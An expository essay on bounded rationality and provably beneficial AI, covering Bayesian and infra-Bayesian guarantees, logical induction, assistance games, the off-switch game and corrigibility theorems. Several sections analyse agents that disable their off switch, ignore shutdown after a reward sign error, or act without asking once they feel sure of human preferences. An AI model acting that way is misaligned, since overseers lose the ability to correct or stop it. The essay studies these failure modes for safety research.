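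A Bayesian predictor has a bound on its error that holds even if all its hypotheses are false, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Suppose a hypothesis h has a prior probability of 1/1,024. The probability that the predictor assigns to any data is the sum of the probabilities that its hypotheses assign, weighted by their priors, so it is at least 1/1,024 of the probability that h assigns. If we measure error in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the predictor's total error is at most 10 bits more than h's after any number of observations.

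But the best hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose that floods follow 12% of evenings at random, and that the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, 5% and 30%. The 5% hypothesis fits the data better in the long run, so the forecaster becomes almost certain of it. The controller then holds the water every evening at an expected cost of 12, when releasing it would cost 10. Its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best alternative in a stated comparison class, grows by 2 every evening. Demski and Garrabrant note that existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, unlike those for its predictions, require realizability.

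### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address this problem. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value over the set. A hypothesis can describe some regularities of the environment and leave the rest open.

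For example, a hypothesis might be that the probability of a flood each evening is between 0.05 and 0.2 and may vary in any way within this range. In the worst case, holding the water has an expected cost of 20, and releasing it costs 10. So the agent releases it, and its expected cost is at most 10 per evening on every river whose flood probability stays within the range, including rivers that no program on the designer's list could simulate.

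An agent can also consider several such sets and learn which of them fits. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It gives upper bounds on the regret of an algorithm called IUCB, and lower bounds that show how much regret is unavoidable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies environments with changing states. In one family of hypotheses it considers, each hypothesis specifies a recommended action for each state. It predicts that if the agent takes that action, the immediate reward plus some function of the next state will be at least c on average, and it makes no prediction about other actions.

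Planning for the worst case can make the agent too pessimistic. If floods follow 5% of evenings, the agent that releases the water takes a loss of 10 when it could have taken a loss of 5. Its regret is still zero, because regret is measured against the best worst-case result for the set, not the best result on the actual river. If the set allows any flood probability from 0 to 1, the agent will release the water every evening of a drought. A weaker form of realizability is also still required, since the real river has to belong to one of the sets.

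### The best program for a mail sorter

Neither AIXI nor the basic infra-Bayesian decision rule accounts for computation time. Russell and Subramanian instead look for the best program that a given machine can run, and they construct one for a machine that sorts mail. The sorter reads each zip code with neural networks and has to send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives.

The proof needs only each network's run time t and its quality q, the probability that it reads a zip code correctly. The machine runs a fixed sequence of networks on each letter. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the best network that has finished.

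If the next letter always arrives at the same time, the best program is the most accurate single network that can finish by then. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the utility by c, the best program is the single network with the highest q − ct. If arrival times are random, a quick, inaccurate network can provide an answer in case the next letter comes early.

Suppose three networks have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs them in this order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the third is always too late. The letter has a 50% chance of arriving when only the first network has finished, and a 30% chance of arriving after the second has finished. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The most accurate network alone would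 score only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the next letter usually arrives before it finishes. The middle network alone also scores 0.25, so running the quick network first adds nothing in this case.

Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence always runs the networks in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, this still leaves 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by filling in a table. The entry S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with network i finishing at time t:

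S(i, t) = max_{k < i} [ S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) · (1 − P(t)) ]

Here P(t) is the probability that the next letter has arrived by time t. Finishing network i raises the quality of the available answer from qₖ to qᵢ, which helps only if the letter hasn't arrived yet. In the example, the first network adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the second adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25 again. The best entry in the finished table belongs to an optimal program. For 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40, the computation takes about a million steps.

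In a simulation with 40 such networks, the best sequence and the best single network both performed best at around six letters per minute, where the sequence was about 7% better without extra hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times became less predictable. The simulation used an assumed formula for how accuracy rises with run time and did not test real networks.

### Learning the networks from experience

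So far, the designer has known every q and t and the distribution of arrival times. Russell and Subramanian also consider a sorter whose networks and quality estimates come from training episodes. Their result for this sorter is an early guarantee for an agent with learned components.

They assume a learning algorithm that finds, for each run time, a network within ε of the best one available, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also assume that each quality estimate is within ε_q of the true quality, with probability at least 1 − δ_q. If the optimal sequence has m networks, then the value of the learned program falls short of the optimum by at most

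ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q).

The first term is the loss from using slightly worse networks. The second has a factor of 2 because the sequencing algorithm might overrate the sequence it picks by ε_q and underrate a better one by ε_q. For example, if ε is 0.02, ε_q is 0.01, m is 5 and both failure probabilities are 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 with 99% probability. By a standard statistical bound, about 38,000 fresh letters are enough to estimate one network's quality this accurately.

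This proof treats each network as a black box and combines a theorem about the written sequencing rule with statistical premises about the learned parts. The quality estimates are easy to obtain by counting errors on a sample. It is much harder to guarantee that training finds a network within ε of the best, and Russell and Subramanian cite such results only for some classes of rules. The letters must also keep coming from the same distribution. If a new customer starts sending mail with unusual handwriting, the old quality estimates may be wrong, and the theorem provides no way to detect this. The learner is also outside the agent, which does not change after deployment.

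### Good enough on a faster machine

It is probably too hard to find the exact best program for most tasks. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it on machine M if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

where V* is the worst-case value over environments of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program would need only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems. The definition is only useful if k is small.

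One advantage of this standard is that a single program can meet it for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three networks above, it runs nothing, then the 2-second network twice, then the 7-second network. On a machine four times as fast, the 7-second network finishes after (2 + 2 + 7)/4 = 2.75 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.7. At that point, the optimal sequence on the original machine has an answer of quality only 0.2, and it never gets above 0.5. A factor of four is enough in general because the runs up to any deadline in the series together take less than twice that deadline, and the first deadline in the series that is long enough is never more than twice as long as necessary.

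### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent with limited time also has to deal with mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who don't know all the consequences of what they believe.

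"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow "deductive process" adds proved theorems to a list, and the reasoner publishes new prices. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell at those prices. We value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the listed theorems under propositional logic alone. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit.

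This way of valuing shares matters for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts it with a market that pays out only when somebody proves a sentence. Prices in such a market would measure provability, so shares in an undecidable sentence and in its negation would both be worth nothing. In a logical inductor, the prices of these two shares add up to 1 in the limit.

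Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits. A trader can sell a hundred shares for $15 and expect to pay out about $10 when the deductive process reaches those digits. The trader can limit its losses and still make unlimited profits by keeping its stakes small until earlier bets are settled. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance.

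Each day, the algorithm that produces these prices considers more traders from a list of all the efficient ones and combines their trades into those of one "supertrader". It then publishes prices at which the supertrader would make no trades; such prices always exist. Since the supertrader cannot exploit the market, neither can any trader on the list.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from this one criterion, including that the probabilities become consistent in the limit and that the reasoner learns patterns in mathematical facts long before it can prove the individual cases. But they call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and the results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion permits absurd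 probabilities for the first thousand years of use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory does not provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

### Learning which promises to trust

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions. An agent that uses the inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility needs probabilities for the results of actions it never takes. Bets about those results are never settled, so no trader can profit from correcting a bad price. The dogmatic prior causes a similar problem for AIXI.

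Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid these probabilities by judging only the rewards that the agent actually receives. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number to it, which they call a promise. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

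- No overestimation: in the limit, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The sum of reward minus promise over those tests must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

For example, suppose that in round t the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed option and promises 0.6. The option always pays that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.6 in the limit. If it can't predict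 the digits, betting pays only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the guaranteed option in almost every round. If the guaranteed option paid 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 would force the agent to favor the bet in the same way.

An algorithm can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money when it wins, but its allowances add up to infinity, so it always gets another chance.

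Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 0.9 from betting on the digits, and the second promises the certain 0.6. The first must bid at least 0.6 to win and then receives 0.5 on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.1 per win. Its allowance over a million rounds is about 14.4, so it can expect to win at most about 144 times.

The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. The agent also cares only about the reward in the current round. It must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects, so the theory is poorly suited to decisions in which one test could be fatal. For example, the agent would eventually test a hypothesis that promises great rewards for opening every gate at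 once.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove their main results only for the limit, but we can also work out bounds for the auction over a finite number of rounds. Because no account goes below zero, the agent's total overestimate is at most the total allowance, about 24 over a million rounds. This is a strong guarantee, but good hypotheses may have to wait a long time to win the auction. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 0.5 and a certain 0.6, the first hypothesis recommends the 0.5, and only the tenth recommends the 0.6. The tenth may need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough allowance to outbid the first. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 660 rounds but raise the limit on the total overestimate over a million rounds to about 3,300. Even then, the wait grows with the fourth power of a hypothesis's position on the list, and a useful hypothesis could be very far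 down.

### How the results compare

The guarantees that hold at finite time require accurate information from the start, such as a suitable prior or measured network qualities. Logical inductors and the auction algorithm require much less information, but their general guarantees hold only in the limit.

| Result | Property | Comparison class | Main premises | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
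| Bayesian prediction | Total error at most log(1/prior) above that of h | Any hypothesis h on the list | h has positive prior probability | At every finite time |
| AIXI, average reward | Highest expected reward | All policies, averaged using the prior | Unlimited computation; a suitable prior | From the first step |
| AIXI, self-prediction | Correct value for its own policy | The policy's true value | Realizability; unlimited computation | In the limit |
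| Infra-Bayesian bandits | Bounded regret | The best worst-case value for the true set | The environment stays within one of the sets | At finite time |
| Mail sorter | Highest expected value | All sequences of the given networks | Known qualities, run times and arrival distribution | At finite time |
| Learned mail sorter | Within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum | The best sequence of learnable networks | Successful training; unchanged distribution | At finite time, with high probability |
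| Asymptotic bounded optimality | At least equal worst-case value, given a machine k times as fast | All programs on the original machine | Sufficiently complex environments | At finite time |
| Logical induction | No exploitation | Polynomial-time traders | A process that keeps listing theorems | In the limit |
| Bounded inductive rationality | No overestimation; coverage of every hypothesis | Efficiently computable hypotheses | Repeated decisions; affordable tests | In the limit |

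## Proving that an agent serves people

The theorems in the previous section take the agent's objective as given. If the designer specifies the wrong one, a more rational agent may do more harm. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell instead proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. If someone reaches for the off switch, for example, the machine should conclude that it was probably about to do something they don't want.

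The book also describes the kind of theorem that would justify the phrase "provably beneficial". It would say that if a machine has certain components, connected in a certain way, and its learning algorithms optimise certain internal rewards, then with very high probability its behaviour is "very close in value (for humans) to the best possible behavior" of any machine with the same computational and physical abilities. This is close to bounded optimality, except that value means value to people. Russell wants the theorem to hold however capable the components become. The existing theorems are about small games, and he says we are a long way from proving this one for really intelligent machines.

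### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a game between a human and a machine, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set S of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the true preferences θ
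- a prior over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The human knows θ and the machine does not. Both players see every state and each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. The machine is supposed to learn what the human wants without adopting those wants as its own. For example, a machine that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without wanting coffee itself.

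The human also has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the true value is 0.49. A human who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine would infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, a machine that infers that θ is near 0.5 will make 50 of each, and the total rises to 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations, in which the human acts as if the machine were not there, are in general not part of the best pair of policies.

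*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the full state, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. So in some optimal pair, the machine's actions depend only on the current state and its posterior over θ. But calling a pair the best assumes that the person and the machine can agree on their policies in advance. A real person may take the action their policy prescribes for some other reason.

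The reduced problem is still very hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning over beliefs as intractable at run time and gives an exact solution for games in which the machine's uncertainty can be resolved in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which both players learn, and gives efficient algorithms whose regret is measured against 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable value. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

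### The off-switch theorem

Suppose the reservoir controller could lower the lake by a metre to water the farms downstream. The residents know whether they care more about the harvest or their boats, but the controller doesn't. Let U be the value to the residents of lowering the lake, where doing nothing is worth 0. The controller can lower the lake without asking them, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the residents to allow it or switch the controller off.

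Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice. If the residents veto the plan exactly when U is negative, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of the other two options, the controller gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting, where E is the average under the controller's beliefs. Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 in every case, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0.

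For example, suppose the controller considers every value of U from −40 to 60 equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the controller waits, U has a 60% chance of being positive and averages 30 when it is, so waiting is worth 18. The gain of 8 is the average harm the veto prevents, since U is negative 40% of the time and then averages −20.

The gain depends on the veto being informative about U. If lightning switched the controller off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 5.

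The gain falls to zero when the controller is sure that U is not negative, or that it is not positive. Suppose the average stays at 10 and the range narrows to between 10 − w and 10 + w. For w above 10, the gain is (w − 10)²/(4w), which is 8 when w is 50 and 1.25 when w is 20. Once w is 10 or less, the gain is 0. Waiting and acting then have the same expected value, so any drawback to asking would lead the controller to act without asking. If asking took up 2 units' worth of the residents' time, the controller would stop asking once w fell below about 24.

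Designers could strengthen the incentive by making the controller more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it worse at its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more options.

### People who make mistakes

The theorem assumes that the residents never veto a good plan or allow a bad one. If they instead make the wrong choice with probability e, however much is at stake, waiting in the original example is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, which exceeds 10 only if e is below about 31%. The limit falls to 10% if w is 20 and to 0.8% if w is 12. The less uncertainty the controller has about U, the more reliable the residents must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

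Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the plan with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's choice responds strongly to U. The second is the cost of being overruled by someone whose choices have nothing to do with U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human error.

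Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar trade-off: when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Not deferring to toddlers is reasonable, but the machine also has to judge whose decisions are unreliable, and the theorem doesn't protect the residents if the machine misjudges theirs.

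### A sign error

The averages in the theorem use the machine's own beliefs, which can be wrong if a programmer makes a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the machine's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human tells the machine about θ can change its choice.

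If θ is 1, the result is a loss of 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The game never yields more than 2, so its expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. As with the dogmatic prior, the theorem still holds for a machine that behaves badly.

One reply is that designers should represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend. Carey answers that the machine would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that the machine obey every order for a trial period, and keep obeying forever if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey's counterexample is a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad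 one and always performs the bad one. It sees the human order "the action" every time, so its model predicts every order correctly and passes the test.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. In the example, if the code forces the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working machine obeys the first order and scores 1, while a faulty one ignores it but then shuts down and scores 0, for an average of 0.9. The module fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't fix this reliably. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts itself down. If the reward makes the machine exactly indifferent once it reaches the button, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it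 do so. Carey still thinks it feasible to describe a machine that keeps its module within the framework of assistance games.

### Fully updated deference

A machine with correct beliefs might also stop deferring because it has learned enough. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine has an incentive to wait because the human's decision reveals information, and it loses that incentive when it can get the same information another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that if pressing the switch is not the only source of information about U, the machine may disable the switch, learn U from another source and then decide.

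Suppose the residents make mistakes 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 15.4. If the controller could learn U exactly from the town's records, it would do better to disable the switch, read the records and lower the lake only if U is positive, which is worth 18.

Within the model, the residents lose nothing when the controller has learned U correctly, because it will do what they want. But its incentive to wait for them also shrinks when it becomes confident of something false. The forecaster in the previous section that considered only flood rates of 5% and 30% became almost certain of the wrong one, and a controller whose set Θ leaves out the residents' real preferences can make the same mistake. More data then increases its confidence and reduces its incentive to wait, when the residents most need the switch. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether designers can make Θ broad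 enough, and nobody has proved that they can.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, someone wants to delete some files and knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

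| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any question is about modern code, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares all its goals.

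If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. There is also one in which it never waits if the assistant knows everything the human knows, and this second result is a formal version of fully updated deference. Garber and colleagues show that, between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant wait less.

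Enough communication can solve the problem. If the assistant in the example can report which code it has, the human will run only compatible code, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant never has to act alone. In general, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. When communication is more limited, adding even one possible message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that rarely does.

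Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may be undesirable even when it raises the human's own payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They also assume that asking the human does not itself lower the payoff, and cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original result depends on this assumption too.

### Behaviour does not determine preferences

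All these games assume that the machine knows how people's behaviour depends on their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the machine cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

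For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function, namely the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. This resembles the earlier result that every policy is optimal for some utility function, but here even assuming that people are trying to maximise something does not narrow down what it is.

We would normally deal with a problem like this by preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as possible:

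- The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The person gets a reward for each action that π recommends, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for each action that π recommends, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of someone's preferences and biases is likely to be more complicated than these. For every sensible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes, is about equally simple and predicts exactly the same behaviour. A veto of the reservoir controller's plan could therefore come from residents who dislike the plan or from residents who like it but systematically choose what they don't want. If the controller assumed the second explanation, it would value waiting at −8 and lower the lake at once.

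The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because it depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible explanation is the simplest in some contrived languages. They propose building in "normative assumptions" about people's planning or rewards, which observations cannot supply. They suggest that people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Assistance games also make a normative assumption, through π(U), that people are more likely to allow a plan the better it is for them. This is plausible, but a guarantee that rests on it can't be checked by observing more behaviour.

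An agent also rarely has only one person's preferences to consider. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a machine that serves several people who want different things. Impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and people may have reason to exaggerate. A boat owner, for example, might demonstrate a much stronger preference for a full lake than they have. Fickinger and colleagues study games in which people demonstrate their preferences by choosing options for themselves, so that to mislead the machine they must choose options they like less.

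### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The two share a score, which rises by 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

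Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that directly adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and its reward also depended on what the human did, so it mainly learned that building was usually a mistake. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

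Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. During training, a search procedure uses the last two to simulate possible futures, and the policy learns to imitate the result of the search. The assistant trains with a simulated human and then works with it on houses that it has not seen before:

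| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The choice of model for the simulated human matters a great deal. Models that assumed people build near-optimally built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The best models combined search with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. With an assistant trained on one of these models, the simulated human needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper reduced the number only to 241.

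Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. When the assistant built a wall too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale, but no theorem covers it. In the mathematical game, the machine acts on an exact posterior over θ, whereas here a trained network approximates that posterior with unknown accuracy. The last row of the table shows that the finished assistant doesn't need the search, so a learned policy can choose every action, leaving no written decision rule to prove anything about. The experiment also avoids most of the objections above, because the reward function is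 correct by construction, every goal is a house, and the game has no off switch.

### Nayebi's corrigibility theorem

Another approach is to reward deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for this: the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, does not try to press the button itself, ensures that any agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

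*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims to give the first implementable framework with provable guarantees of corrigibility. One earlier proof is in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), which constructs a safety layer for utility-maximising agents, proves that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", and tests it in simulations. Nayebi's theorem is particularly relevant here because it allows for learned components.

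The agent maximises a weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅ of five separate utility functions, or "heads":

| Head | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in how achievable a set of other goals is |
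| U₅, task | Value of the task itself, between −B and B |

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that the task cannot outweigh the safety heads. For example, let B be 1 and let the weights be 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the first term by 100. Truthfulness, impact and the task together can change by at most 40 + 10 + 2 = 52, so waiting still scores at least 48 higher. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has minimal impact, and then does as well as it can at the task. Unlike the off-switch theorem, this result doesn't require the machine to be uncertain or the human to be rational.

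An agent that asks permission may still be useless or harmful. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, and needs two more assumptions to show that people are no worse off with the agent. The first is that shutting down has a value of at least zero on average. The second is that the human switches the agent off whenever its plan has a lower expected value than shutdown, which is much of what the off-switch theorem required of people.

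The guarantee also covers only agents that keep these five heads. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the rewritten agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by considering an agent that does something catastrophic exactly when some other program halts. A general safety checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi therefore proposes checking only a limited number of steps.

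In practice, the heads would be learned. Suppose the learned total is always within ε_model of the true one, and the agent's policy is within ε_ctrl of the best. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C is the sum of 1/Δ₁, 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δ₃, and the Δs are the margins by which the safety heads win. In the example, the margins can be 48, 28 and 8, so C is about 0.18. If both errors are 0.02, the probability of failure is at most about 1.8%. But the weights add up to 111, so each head would have to be accurate to within about 0.0002. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because it would also multiply the effect of each head's error by ten.

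The theorem for T rounds applies only to agents that discount the future very steeply, and even then its guarantee is weak unless the errors are extremely small. It requires each margin to exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The smallest margin is less than α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now, whereas reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor of about 0.99. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which is more than 400 million for ten rounds when γ is below 1/9.

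Another problem with the multi-round guarantee of benefit is that it applies only if g, the lowest expected task value after any safe history, is at least B. No task value can exceed B, so g would have to equal B, and the permitted error would then be zero.

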